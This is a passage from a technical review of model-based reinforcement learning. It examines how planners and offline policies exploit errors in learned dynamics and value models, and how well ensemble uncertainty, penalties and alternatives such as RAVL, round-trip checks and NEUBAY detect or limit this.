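An attacker on an image classifier changes one input, whereas a planner chooses a whole sequence of actions. After the first step, the learned dynamics model starts each prediction from the state it predicted last. If the model wrongly predicts that a certain torque lifts the robot's body, its next prediction starts from a posture that may not occur in the data, where larger errors are likely. The planner compares sequences only by total predicted reward, so it tends to keep those whose errors raise that total.

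Planning with ensembles of neural networks largely goes back to PETS, which scores an action sequence by

$$\sum_{\tau}\frac1P\sum_{p=1}^{P}r(s_\tau^p,a_\tau),$$

the predicted reward $r$ averaged over the $P=20$ simulated copies of the robot and added up over the time steps $\tau$. Nothing in this score penalizes disagreement. If one of the five networks predicts a total reward of 200 for some plan and the other four predict 100, the plan scores 120 and beats one for which all five predict 110. Chua and colleagues thought that separating out epistemic uncertainty would be useful for directing exploration, but left this to future work. The ensemble protects PETS only through averaging, which leaves the shared error in place.

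In one comparison of models, planning with an ensemble of networks that output variances earned the most reward on every task except the simplest, balancing a pole on a cart. But a single network with a variance output ranked above an ensemble without variance outputs, so having several networks was not the main reason for the gains. The comparison also doesn't show whether the networks' predictions differed on the plans whose reward they overestimated.

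### Stronger planners on the same model

Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*, described planning as an adversarial attack on the planner's own model. They compared the cross-entropy method, the sampling procedure in PETS, with Adam, a standard gradient method. On the cart-pole task, which has one control, predicted and true rewards agreed, and neither planner exploited the model. On the half-cheetah task, which has six controls, they used a model trained on only five episodes. As the search went on, the true reward of the gradient planner's action sequence fell while the predicted reward stayed high. The cross-entropy method showed the same effect, but more weakly.

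More training data does not necessarily prevent a planner from exploiting a model's errors. Boney and colleagues trained a single recurrent network on about half a million steps from a simulated chemical reactor with three valves. After 10,000 gradient steps, the planner had found a sequence of abrupt valve changes that met the production target in the model. In the simulated plant, the same sequence drove the pressure over its limit.

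They then trained three real PETS ensembles on the half-cheetah for 300 episodes each and ran every planner for five episodes per ensemble. The cross-entropy method scored 10,955 on average. Adam failed completely because its actions drove the simulator into unstable states. Averaging over five networks was therefore enough for the cross-entropy method but did not help with Adam, a stronger planner, on the same model.

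Their remedy measures how familiar a plan is. A *denoising autoencoder* $g$ is a network that learns to remove artificial noise from recorded states and actions. For Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma_n^2$, the best possible denoiser satisfies

$$g(x)-x=\sigma_n^2\,\nabla_x\log p(x),$$

where $p$ is the density of the noisy data, so it moves an unusual input toward more typical ones. The planner subtracts a multiple of $\|g(x)-x\|^2$ from the predicted reward. With this penalty, Adam earned 12,796 and the cross-entropy method 12,967. The returns had standard deviations of around 3,000, so the improvement for the cross-entropy method is much less certain than the rescue of Adam. The penalty also has a cost when the robot is still learning, since it discourages exploration. Agents that trained with it learned quickly at first but stopped improving after about ten episodes, below the level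 that PETS eventually reaches.

Adam's failure shows that averaging is not a sufficient defense. It is unclear whether the five networks disagreed about the bad plans, because neither planner used their disagreement and Boney and colleagues did not report it.

### Replaying exploitative policies in the true simulator

Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) measured this directly in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They used logged data from two simulated robots, the half-cheetah and the one-legged Hopper. The data came from D4RL, a standard benchmark whose datasets come from policies ranging from random to expert. They trained an ensemble on each dataset, by default seven networks that each output a mean and a variance.

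The first test was mild. The ensemble was trained on one dataset, and its uncertainty and error were computed on other datasets for the same robot, which different policies had collected. These inputs were unfamiliar, but no one had used the ensemble to select them.

For the second test, they let policies exploit the model. They trained policies inside it for 500 iterations, from four random starts and with no uncertainty penalty. They then compared each policy's predicted return with its return in the true environment. From the policies whose return the model overestimated, they took the five worst cases and ran them in the model, recording the uncertainty at every step. Finally, they loaded each imagined state and action into MuJoCo, the physics simulator behind the benchmark, to compute the true next state. The squared distance between the predicted and true next states is the error that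 the uncertainty should have revealed.

The table shows the rank correlation between uncertainty and error for six uncertainty measures. A value of 1 means that the measure ranks the errors perfectly, and 0 means that its ranking is unrelated to the order of the errors.

| Measure | What it computes | Half-cheetah: other datasets | Half-cheetah: exploitative policies | Hopper: other datasets | Hopper: exploitative policies |
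|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble standard deviation | Spread of the averaged prediction, noise included | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Ensemble variance | The same spread, squared | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Maximum pairwise difference | Largest distance between two members' means | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Maximum aleatoric | Largest noise variance that any member reports | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
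| Log-likelihood variance | Spread of the members' log-likelihoods for a sampled next state | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Leave-one-out divergence | KL divergence of one member from the rest | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

So exploitation made the best measure clearly less informative on one robot but no less informative on the other. If uncertainty and error were related as in a bivariate Gaussian, the drop in rank correlation from 0.82 to 0.61 would mean that the worse of two predictions had the higher uncertainty about 72% of the time instead of 81%, compared with 50% for guessing.

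The maximum pairwise difference is the only measure based purely on disagreement. The ensemble standard deviation also includes the average predicted noise variance, and the maximum aleatoric measure uses only predicted noise variance. Because the simulated robots have no noise, the variance a network predicts is in effect an estimate of its own typical error, and using that variance works about as well as comparing networks. Adding members to the ensemble helped in some settings and hurt in others.

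These results suggest that an optimizer doesn't find only confident mistakes, but they have two limits. First, the policies were trained without an uncertainty penalty, so they had no incentive to choose inputs where the uncertainty was low. A policy that also minimizes uncertainty chooses different inputs, and the correlation could be lower on those. Second, the test measures error as the distance between two states, regardless of its effect on the reward. An optimizer gains only from errors that raise the predicted reward, and an uncertainty measure could rank errors well overall but rank these badly.

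Lu and colleagues also looked at single simulated runs. Errors tend to become more likely as a run gets longer, but they appear as spikes, after which the model often returns to accurate predictions. This suggests using the uncertainty to flag spikes. Lu and colleagues labeled the largest 10%, 5% or 1% of errors as spikes and tested how well each uncertainty measure detects them.

| Ensemble standard deviation as an alarm | Largest 10% of errors | Largest 5% | Largest 1% |
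|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a spike has higher uncertainty than an ordinary error | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Average precision | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Average precision of a random alarm | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Average precision is the share of alarms that are real, averaged over thresholds from strict to lenient. The first and second rows look contradictory only because spikes are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 predictions are spikes, and a threshold catches half of them. If the uncertainties of both groups followed Gaussians with equal spread, a value of 0.93 in the first row would imply about 180 false alarms alongside the 50 real ones. This may be acceptable for a penalty, since a false alarm only reduces the reward somewhat, but the optimizer can still exploit the 50 missed spikes.

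The same alarms were worse at finding inputs far from the data. For the farthest 10% of state-action pairs, the first number in the table falls from 0.90 to 0.79. In one Hopper run, the model made a large error close to its training data and later predicted accurately at some distance from it. A policy penalized for uncertainty can therefore still use unfamiliar states that the model happens to predict well, whereas Boney and colleagues penalize unfamiliarity itself.

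### Ranking errors and getting their size right

Lu and colleagues regard it as an advantage that correlations ignore the scale of the uncertainties, since algorithms rescale the penalty anyway. But this means their results cannot show whether the uncertainties are large enough. If errors were ten times larger on exploited inputs than on the data while the reported uncertainties stayed in the same range, the uncertainties could still rank the exploited inputs perfectly by error. A penalty with a multiplier chosen on the data would then be ten times too small on those inputs.

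Some of their other results suggest that the size of the penalty matters in practice. When they tuned the penalty for each dataset, the best multiplier for the ensemble standard deviation on Hopper was 4.5 with random data and 37 with data from a medium-quality policy. The standard deviation and the variance rank errors almost identically, but they performed differently as penalties. The variance never led to high performance on Hopper, but it did better than the standard deviation on HalfCheetah.

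The size of an uncertainty estimate can be wrong before any optimizer is involved. Benechehab, Thomas and Kégl (2024), in *Deep Autoregressive Density Nets vs Neural Ensembles for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, checked calibration on held-out Hopper data by comparing how often outcomes fell below each predicted quantile with how often they should have. On the medium-quality dataset, the largest gap was 23 percentage points for an ensemble and 6 for a single *autoregressive* network, which predicts the state one variable at a time and uses each prediction for the next. The ensemble's intervals were too wide, probably because each member's variance already covered its error and the ensemble formula added the disagreement between members. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues had built intervals from disagreement alone and found them too narrow, so whether intervals are too wide or too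 narrow depends on what goes into the estimate.

Good calibration for one step also does not guarantee good calibration for many. After ten steps, the gap was 14 points for the ensemble and 11 for the autoregressive network on the same data, but the ensemble was better calibrated on the other three datasets. All of these checks used recorded actions. Benechehab and colleagues did not measure whether intervals that are too wide on those actions become too narrow on exploited inputs.

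Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2021) report a more pessimistic result in *COMBO*, which presents an offline reinforcement learning method that doesn't use uncertainty estimates. They found that uncertainty predicted true model error poorly on two tasks that require behavior unlike the data. In one, the half-cheetah must jump as high as possible, though the policies that collected the data had learned to run. In the other, a four-legged robot must run at an angle of 30 degrees instead of straight ahead. For each task, they scaled uncertainty and error to lie between 0 and 1 and fitted a straight line to predict error from uncertainty.

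This is weaker evidence against ensembles than it first appears. The measure was the largest noise variance of any member, so the test did not assess disagreement. A measure can also rank errors well without fitting a straight line closely. In Lu and colleagues' test with exploitative policies on the half-cheetah, the same measure had a rank correlation of 0.58 but a linear correlation of only 0.42. The two papers may describe much the same behavior, although the new tasks probably also take the robot further from its data. Yu and colleagues suggest that poor uncertainty estimates might be the main reason earlier methods did worse than COMBO on these tasks. However, COMBO also differs from those methods in how it learns the value of actions, and the test does not isolate the effect of the estimates.

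### Disagreement is not a measure of danger

Designers sometimes want an uncertainty estimate to keep a robot safe as well as to show when its predictions are unreliable. In *Learning from World Feedback*, Wang (2026) tested the safety use on a simulated robot that must reach a goal in a ten-by-ten-meter arena with eight fixed and four moving obstacles. The robot senses its surroundings with 32 laser beams and doesn't observe how the obstacles move. Wang trained four kinds of model on the same 200 episodes and used the same planner with each, comparing 50 action sequences at each step.

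| Model | Prediction error over ten steps | Average reward | Episodes ending in a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent latent model | 0.72 | −1.97 | 12% |
| Ensemble of three networks with a physics formula | 0.90 | −4.49 | 38% |
| One network with a physics formula | 1.18 | −2.54 | 18% |
| One network without it | 1.47 | −2.15 | 14% |

The three single models earned statistically equivalent rewards even though their errors differed by a factor of two. Wang's explanation is that hidden variables, such as the obstacles' motion, shift the predictions for all candidate plans by similar amounts and so leave their ranking unchanged. The ensemble was an exception, because averaging models of the third type lowered the prediction error but doubled the collisions.

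Next, Wang kept the model and planner fixed and added a penalty on uncertainty. Collisions rose from 26% without the penalty to 30% with a weight of 1 and 34% with a weight of 5. A penalty on closeness to the obstacles that the lasers currently detect reduced collisions to 1% at the larger weight. A small network trained on past episodes to predict collisions reduced them to 14%.

The rise from 26% to 34% is less certain than the contrast with the laser signal. Each rate comes from 200 episodes, and for independent samples of that size, a difference of eight points is about 1.7 standard errors. Wang ran the same episodes under every penalty, which may make the comparison more precise, but the only reported test is for the difference between the uncertainty penalty and the collision predictor. Only the ensemble provides disagreement between networks, so for single models Wang used the spread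 of 20 Monte Carlo dropout predictions.

More importantly, the experiment tests a different claim from the one at issue in model exploitation. Without a penalty, the planner's cost includes only the predicted distance to the goal and a small term for large actions, so a planner with a perfect model could still choose to drive into an obstacle. The laser penalty adds obstacle avoidance to the objective. Wang also correlated uncertainty with closeness to obstacles rather than with the model's error, and found a correlation of 0.11. The correlation was slightly negative near moving obstacles, because the model predicts an obstacle well once the robot has seen it. An accurate uncertainty estimate should behave this way, since a predictable obstacle can still be dangerous. Wang limits the conclusion to tasks with hidden variables and abrupt costs, and notes that uncertainty penalties behave more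 sensibly in fully observed, smooth tasks.

### Adversarial plans in latent world models

Many recent planners work from camera images. Their *latent world model* encodes an image as a list of numbers and predicts how a sequence of actions will change that list. The planner searches for actions whose predicted result is closest to the encoded goal image. Most tests of exploitation in these systems use only one predictor, so they show which errors an ensemble would have to detect but not whether it would detect them.

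*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) ran planners on three released models and executed the current plan after every search round. In one task, Wall, the robot must pass through a door between two rooms, and the cross-entropy method compares 300 action sequences per round. The method's plans solved 56% of the problems after 11 rounds, 39% after the standard 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted distance to the goal kept falling.

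The *adversarial rate* in their paper is the share of problems that the plan solved after an earlier round but that the final plan fails to solve. They measured it for thirteen combinations of model, task and planner. The second planner, MPPI, averages the candidate sequences, giving more weight to those with lower predicted cost.

| World model | Task | Adversarial rate, cross-entropy method | Adversarial rate, MPPI |
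|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | Wall | 52% | 68% |
| JEPA-WM | Wall | 14% | 32% |
| LeWM | Reacher (robot arm) | 47% | – |
| LeWM | Cube (moving a cube) | 16% | 17% |
| LeWM | TwoRoom (navigation) | 7% | 7% |
| LeWM | PushT (pushing a block) | 8% | – |
| JEPA-WM | PushT | 6% | – |
| DINO-WM | PushT | 0% | – |
| DINO-WM | PointMaze (navigation) | 0% | – |

The rate exaggerates the harm of a long search because it counts every problem that any of 30 plans happened to solve. On Cube, the final plan failed on 16% of those problems, but the overall success rate fell only from 68% at the best round to 64% at the end. On Wall, the loss is large by either measure, but frequent replanning can hide it. The released procedure for Wall stops each search after ten rounds and then plans again, and 88% of attempts succeeded by the second plan.

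Gradient search shows the same pattern. *CriticJEPA* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) used a single fixed world model to steer a four-legged robot through a maze. The first 10 gradient steps reduced the true distance to the current target from 25.3 to 23.0, in the model's own units. After 90 steps the true distance was 23.4, but the amount by which the model underestimated it had nearly doubled. Predicted and true distances had an average rank correlation of 0.41 across eight recorded action sequences from the same situation, but −0.03 across the results of eight separate gradient searches. Part of this drop is expected, since search pushes all eight predictions toward low values and leaves few real differences to rank. In practice, the predictions could no longer be used to pick the best of the eight. Picking the best of 100 sequences from a generator trained on recorded trajectories, without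 any gradient steps, gave a lower true distance of 20.2.

Tian and colleagues tested whether a finished plan shows signs that it will fail. On problems that the search had already solved, they compared later plans that still worked with later plans that failed. They measured how often each score was higher for a failing plan than for a working one, where chance is 50% and a useful score would be close to 100%. The predicted cost reached 51% on Wall and 55% on Cube. Distance from the predicted end state to the nearest training example did slightly worse than chance, because the model predicts that failing plans also end in ordinary-looking states. The best of the other novelty scores reached 63%. None of these scores was ensemble disagreement, so the result does not conflict with the much better detection that Lu and colleagues report.

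Their own remedy, the *round-trip check*, uses a second network that runs the dynamics backward. Given two consecutive predicted states, it infers which actions would lead from one to the other. If the plan contains different actions, its prediction is inconsistent. The three world models predict one state for every block of five actions, and on navigation tasks two states reveal only the total movement: moving two units five times looks the same as moving ten units at once. The check therefore compares sums. If $r(a)$ is the average squared mismatch for a plan $a$ and $\hat c(a)$ its predicted cost, the planner minimizes

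$$\hat c(a)+\beta\,\frac{\sigma(\hat c)}{\sigma(r)}\,r(a),$$

where the two standard deviations $\sigma$, taken over the current candidates, put both terms on the same scale and $\beta$ sets the weight. This raised the success of the final plan from 39% to 76% on Wall and from 64% to 79% on Cube, for at most 3.1% more planning time. For MPPI with JEPA-WM on Wall, success went from 56% to 94%.

The check brought no significant gain on tasks with low adversarial rates, and it lowered JEPA-WM's success on PushT from 67% to 52%. The check is also a learned network, so a longer search can exploit its errors. When the search ran for 60 rounds instead of 30, success with the check dropped from 76% to 65% on Wall but held steady on Cube and TwoRoom.

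Tian and colleagues also tested an ensemble on Wall, the only ensemble test in their paper. They retrained the predictor four times, added the released one, and penalized disagreement among the five. Success rose from 39% with no penalty to 61%, significantly less than the 76% achieved with the round-trip check.

The errors on Wall come from a mistake in the training labels. In the recorded images the robot moves two units for each unit of action, but the stored position labels record only one. The released model learned from both and underestimates by half how far an action moves the robot. Fine-tuning it on corrected labels raised success to 82%, while more training on the original labels made little difference. Every predictor trained on the wrong labels can learn the same error, yet disagreement still helped, perhaps because the bad plans use actions larger than any in the data, where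 the predictors extrapolate differently. Simply limiting actions to the recorded range raised success to 52%, so part of the ensemble's benefit may have come from avoiding extreme actions.

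## Do uncertainty penalties in offline reinforcement learning work for the reason given?

Subtracting an uncertainty penalty from the predicted reward is usually meant to discourage the policy from pursuing rewards that exist only in the model, and the overview *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same reason. Such penalties have raised scores on standard benchmarks, but experiments with a perfect dynamics model suggest that much of this gain has another cause.

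### A lower bound on the true return

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, turned the usual reason into a theorem. Let $\eta(\pi)$ be the true return of a policy $\pi$, which is the expected sum of its rewards when a reward $t$ steps ahead counts $\gamma^t$ as much as an immediate one. Let $\hat\eta(\pi)$ be the return that the learned model predicts. To compare them, imagine running the policy in the model for the first $j$ steps and in the true environment after that. With $j=0$ this gives the true return, and as $j$ grows it approaches the predicted one. Each increase of $j$ by one replaces a single true transition with a predicted one, so the total difference is a sum of one-step effects:

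$$\hat\eta(\pi)-\eta(\pi)=\gamma\sum_{t=0}^\infty\gamma^t\,\mathbb E\left[G(\hat s_t,\hat a_t)\right],\qquad G(s,a)=\mathbb E_{s'\sim\hat T(s,a)}[V(s')]-\mathbb E_{s'\sim T(s,a)}[V(s')].$$

Here $\hat s_t$ and $\hat a_t$ are the states and actions that occur in the model, $\hat T$ and $T$ are the predicted and true distributions of the next state, and $V(s')$ is the true return from $s'$ onward.

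Nobody knows $V$, but if no reward exceeds $r_{\max}$ in size, then $V$ cannot exceed $c=r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. It follows that $|G(s,a)|\le c\,d(s,a)$, where $d(s,a)$ is the most that replacing $T$ with $\hat T$ can change the average of any function with values between −1 and 1. The crucial assumption is that the reported uncertainty covers this error everywhere:

$$u(s,a)\ge d(s,a)\quad\text{for all } s \text{ and } a.$$

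With $\lambda=\gamma c$, every policy then satisfies

$$\eta(\pi)\;\ge\;\tilde\eta(\pi)=\sum_{t=0}^\infty\gamma^t\,\mathbb E\left[r(\hat s_t,\hat a_t)-\lambda u(\hat s_t,\hat a_t)\right].$$

The learner can compute the right side, the penalized return, without the true environment. Since the bound holds for all policies at once, it also holds for the one an optimizer picks, however hard it searches. If $\hat\pi$ maximizes the penalized return, then for any other policy $\pi$,

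$$\eta(\hat\pi)\ge\tilde\eta(\hat\pi)\ge\tilde\eta(\pi)\ge\eta(\pi)-2\lambda\sum_{t=0}^\infty\gamma^t\,\mathbb E\left[u(\hat s_t,\hat a_t)\right],$$

where the last sum runs over the states and actions of $\pi$ in the model. The learned policy is therefore nearly as good as any policy that stays where the uncertainty is small. This should include the policy that collected the data.

*MOReL* (2020) uses a cutoff instead of a gradual penalty. A detector classifies state-action pairs as known or unknown, and a simulated run that reaches an unknown pair ends with a low reward. Its theorem requires the model to be accurate on every pair the detector classifies as known.

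### Where the guarantee stops

Neither MOPO nor MOReL has an uncertainty estimate that meets its theorem's assumption. In MOPO, $u$ is the largest noise that any ensemble member predicts, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this estimator has no theoretical guarantee. It does not measure disagreement between members, though *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes penalties of this family as typically based on disagreement. *MOReL* does measure disagreement, by comparing the largest difference between four networks' predictions with a tuned threshold. An error that all the networks share need not raise either quantity. Newer theory often keeps the same assumption. For example, *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that its value estimates are pessimistic if the penalty covers the model's error.

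The multiplier also departs from the theory. With rewards of at most 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, the theorem requires $\lambda=99$. An error of $d=0.01$ would then reduce the reward by 0.99 per step, almost the entire maximum reward. The problem is worse for the simulated robots because their physics is deterministic. If the true next state is a single point and the model predicts a Gaussian, $d$ is 2, its maximum, however narrow and well centered the Gaussian is. A second version of the theorem measures the distance between predicted and true states instead, but it assumes a limit on how fast the value changes between nearby states, which Yu and colleagues call generally impossible to verify in this setting. In practice, they chose multipliers between 0.5 and 5 for the standard datasets based on final performance in the true environment.

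*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that a provably correct penalty is possible in principle, but that outside the data it would be about as large as the highest possible return. Such a penalty would almost forbid unfamiliar actions, whereas Yu and colleagues wanted to allow them when the expected gain outweighed the risk.

The theorem is about full-length runs in the model, but MOPO's program simulates only one or five steps on the standard datasets, because errors accumulate, and relies on another network to estimate the rest of the return. The theorem does not cover errors in that estimate, and this further gap turned out to matter most on the benchmarks. MOReL's original planner, which simulated 400 to 500 steps at a time, did not have this gap.

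The penalty can still make a large difference. When a four-legged robot had to run at an angle to the direction in its data, MOPO scored 2,531 with the penalty and 19 without it. On a standard half-cheetah dataset, it scored about 6,400 either way. Yu and colleagues also tried using the model's true error, computed with the simulator, as the penalty. This raised the half-cheetah score to 6,984 but lowered the jumping score from 4,017 to 3,819. They took the small gap between the two penalties as a sign that their estimate tracks the error well, but the gap would also be small if success depended little on how closely a penalty tracks the error.

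### What happens with a perfect model

If uncertainty penalties only compensate for model errors, training with an error-free model should work without them. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* by replacing the learned model with the true simulator and leaving the rest of the training procedure unchanged. A perfect model has no uncertainty, so every penalty is zero and the penalized methods become identical. The table compares MOBILE, a leading penalized method, with the researchers' alternative, RAVL, which is conservative about value estimates instead of dynamics. A score of 100 corresponds to expert performance.

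| Robot and dataset | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, medium | 75 | 72 | 79 | 76 |
| Half-cheetah, mixed | 72 | 72 | 75 | 77 |
| Half-cheetah, medium-expert | 108 | 85 | 102 | 109 |
| Hopper, medium | 107 | 17 | 91 | 102 |
| Hopper, mixed | 104 | 72 | 103 | 101 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 113 | 6 | 110 | 107 |
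| Walker2d, medium | 88 | 7 | 86 | 101 |
| Walker2d, mixed | 90 | 8 | 83 | 86 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 115 | 8 | 116 | 104 |

The penalized method's average fell from 97 to 39. The method collapsed on the two-legged Walker2d and on two of the three Hopper datasets, but kept most of its performance on the half-cheetah. In a further test on one Walker2d dataset, Sims and colleagues mixed true next states and rewards into the model's predictions. MOPO failed as the mixture approached the true values, even though they retuned its penalty multiplier over values up to 200.

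The cause lies in how the program estimates the return beyond its short simulated runs, or *rollouts*. A value network $Q(s,a)$ estimates the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterward. Training moves it toward a target that contains its own estimate for the next state $s'$:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow r+\gamma\,Q(s',\pi(s')).$$

In a five-step rollout $s_0,\dots,s_5$, the states $s_0$ to $s_4$ each appear on the left side of the Bellman update, where training corrects their values. The state $s_5$ appears only on the right. This is usually harmless, since the last state of one rollout may be the second of another. But every rollout starts from a recorded state, and there are some states that no policy can reach from a recorded state in fewer than five steps. Sims and colleagues call them *edge-of-reach* states. The learner uses their values in its targets but never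 trains them.

Suppose the right value for such a state is 400, the untrained guess is 500, and each step earns a reward of 4. With $\gamma=0.99$, the preceding state gets a target of $4+0.99\times500=499$ instead of 400. The error shrinks by only 1% with each step back, so it soon reaches states near the data. Guesses that are too high do more harm than guesses that are too low, because the policy steers toward states with high values. Since one network computes all the values, raising the preceding state's value can also raise the guess at the edge, which raises the next target further. Here too the policy exploits a surrogate, in this case the value network rather than the dynamics model.

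The sizes of the value estimates and rewards support this account. When Sims and colleagues trained in learned models without a penalty, the value estimates grew beyond $10^{10}$. At $\gamma=0.99$, accurate estimates of that size would require rewards of about $10^8$ per step. The rewards in the model averaged 4.89, 2.37 and 3.96 on three datasets, compared with 5.01, 2.44 and 3.96 under the true dynamics, so overestimated rewards cannot explain the growth.

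They isolated the mechanism in a toy environment where a point moves across a plane and its action is simply added to its position. The learner had the true dynamics but trained only on ten-step rollouts, while full episodes lasted 30 steps. Its performance improved for the first 25 rounds of training and later collapsed. The final policy moved the point toward an arbitrary edge-of-reach state, regardless of reward. Supplying the correct values only at edge-of-reach states, which made up 0.4% of the states in training, fixed the problem.

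### How much this says about penalties

Sims and colleagues conclude that penalties on the dynamics mostly help by accident. Model uncertainty tends to be higher far from the data, where edge-of-reach states are more common, so penalizing it also limits runaway value estimates. On this account, almost any quantity that grows with distance from the data might have raised the scores. A penalty's success on these benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that it tracks model error.

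The penalty may still track model error. The test with true dynamics removes the penalty, so it cannot show what the penalty measures when the model is wrong. Lu and colleagues measured this directly and found that MOPO's penalty ranked the true errors of exploitative policies moderately well. The evidence for the accidental effect is more modest. The correlation between MOPO's penalty and the disagreement of an ensemble of value networks ranged from 0.27 to 0.49 on three datasets.

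The relative importance of the two problems also depends on the task. Sims and colleagues note that models for the main benchmarks are highly accurate, so the edge-of-reach problem dominates there. In experiments with camera images, they kept an uncertainty penalty on the dynamics alongside RAVL because removing it lowered performance. The nine datasets in the test with true dynamics did not include the task of running at an angle, where MOPO's penalty made its largest difference. The collapse is still a concern for anyone who relies on a penalty, because a better model can shrink the penalty and so remove a safeguard that the value estimates needed.

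### Ensembles of value networks

RAVL trains several value networks, usually ten, and gives them all the same cautious target:

$$Q^n(s,a)\leftarrow r+\gamma\min_i Q^i(s',\pi(s')).$$

RAVL uses the lowest estimate from several value networks. This changes little where training has fixed the values, because the networks nearly agree there. It has more effect at edge-of-reach states, where their estimates differ. The networks did disagree more at these states in the toy environment, and an extra training term encourages such differences. Over twelve standard datasets with learned models, RAVL averaged 77 without any penalty on the dynamics, compared with 80 for MOBILE.

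Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum had warned against such shared targets in *Why So Pessimistic?* (2022). If each network instead uses its own estimate of the next state's value, then with a discount factor of 0.99, a disagreement with a standard deviation of 10 at $s'$ becomes one of 9.9 at $s$. Disagreement at $s$ then reflects uncertainty about everything that may follow. With a shared target, all the networks fit the same number at $s$, so they can agree there even when their estimates at $s'$ differ widely.

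Lowering a target out of caution can lead to optimism when a network extrapolates. If a model fits a straight line through the values $v_1$ and $v_2$ at positions 1 and 2, its prediction at position 3 is $2v_2-v_1$, so lowering the target at position 1 by 10 raises that prediction by 10. Ghasemipour and colleagues showed that repeated updates with shared pessimistic targets can make the final values too high in this way. They proposed training each network toward its own targets and subtracting a multiple of the networks' disagreement only when improving the policy. Their method did especially well on difficult maze tasks.

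Sharing targets may harm RAVL less than methods that need disagreement to carry information back over many steps, because no network is trained at edge-of-reach states and so the networks can still differ there. Even with separate targets, the networks' errors are not independent, because the networks learn from the same data.

### Averaging over possible worlds

An exact posterior needs no penalty, because it is already correct on average at whatever input the optimizer picks. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, try to use this in practice. Their method, NEUBAY, treats an ensemble of 100 dynamics models as samples from a posterior over possible worlds. Where a conservative method prepares for a world near the worst, NEUBAY maximizes the average return:

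$$\max_\pi\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^N J(\pi,m_n),$$

where $J(\pi,m_n)$ is the return of policy $\pi$ in model $m_n$. The policy has a memory, so it can try an action, see what happens and adapt.

They illustrate the advantage with a choice between two slot machines over 100 plays. The first pays out half the time, and the data contain only plays on it. Networks trained on these data disagree roughly ten times as much about the second machine as about the first. A learner with a large enough uncertainty penalty always plays the first machine. The Bayesian learner briefly tries the second and then stays with whichever seems better. It loses a little during the trial if the second machine is worse, but gains for the rest of the game if it is better. If every payout rate for the second machine were equally likely, always playing the better machine would pay 0.625 per play on average, compared with 0.5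 for the first machine alone. A learner that has to find out which machine is better would get somewhat less than 0.625.

In robot control, removing the penalty brings back the overestimated values. *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (2025) describes the dilemma: short rollouts lean on biased value estimates, while long ones accumulate model errors. Ni and colleagues choose long rollouts. After $H$ simulated steps, the target for the first state is

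$$\sum_{j=0}^{H-1}\gamma^j\hat r_{t+j+1}+\gamma^H Q(\hat h_{t+H},\hat a_{t+H}),$$

where $\hat r$ is a predicted reward and $\hat h$ is the history of states, actions and rewards so far. With $\gamma=0.99$, the untrustworthy last term has a weight of 0.95 after five steps, 0.53 after 64 and 0.08 after 256.

NEUBAY limits model errors by using disagreement as a stopping rule. It follows one model throughout a rollout and stops once the 100 models disagree more than they do anywhere in the dataset. It also normalizes the activations inside each dynamics network, which limits how far the predicted state can move per step. In 21 of 23 tasks with 1,000-step episodes, the 75th percentile of rollout length was between 64 and 512 steps.

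When Ni and colleagues lowered the threshold for stopping to the 90th percentile of disagreement in the data, the average score on the D4RL robots fell from 80.1 to 22.5, and many value estimates rose far above the returns actually earned. Stopping sooner means relying less on doubtful model predictions, so it should have helped if model errors were the main problem. This result, from experiments with learned models, agrees with Sims and colleagues' explanation.

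NEUBAY set a new best average score on seven of 33 datasets, and three of those gains were statistically significant. Ni and colleagues call it competitive with the leading conservative methods, but its average was behind on all four benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Datasets | NEUBAY | Strongest method in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL locomotion | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
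| Adroit (robotic hand) | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 (model-based methods only) |
| AntMaze (navigation) | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 (model-based methods only) |

NEUBAY's results depended on the data. It was among the best methods on 5 of 11 low-quality datasets and 5 of 7 medium-quality datasets with moderately broad coverage, but on only 3 of 15 medium-quality datasets with narrow coverage. Ni and colleagues tuned two settings for each dataset by performance in the true environment. This is common in the field, but a truly offline user could not do it.

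Adding a small penalty to NEUBAY barely changed its average D4RL score, while the largest penalty reduced it to 57.4. But on one medium-quality Hopper dataset, a penalty raised the score from 54 to 106. The comparison favors the version without a penalty, because the researchers tuned the other settings for that version. Memory mattered less for locomotion than the slot-machine example suggests. A policy that saw only the current state scored 75.8 on D4RL and did slightly better than the full method on NeoRL, but it failed almost completely in the mazes.

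NEUBAY still relies on disagreement between its models to indicate error. If all 100 models share an error, the stopping rule does not trigger, and the policy can exploit the error for hundreds of simulated steps. The policy's memory will not reliably correct for this in the real environment, because the policy has learned to tell the sampled models apart, and none of them behaves like the real environment in this respect. Using 100 models instead of five raised the D4RL average from 65.9 to 80.1, but it would not remove an error that all the models share.

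### Caution as a second objective

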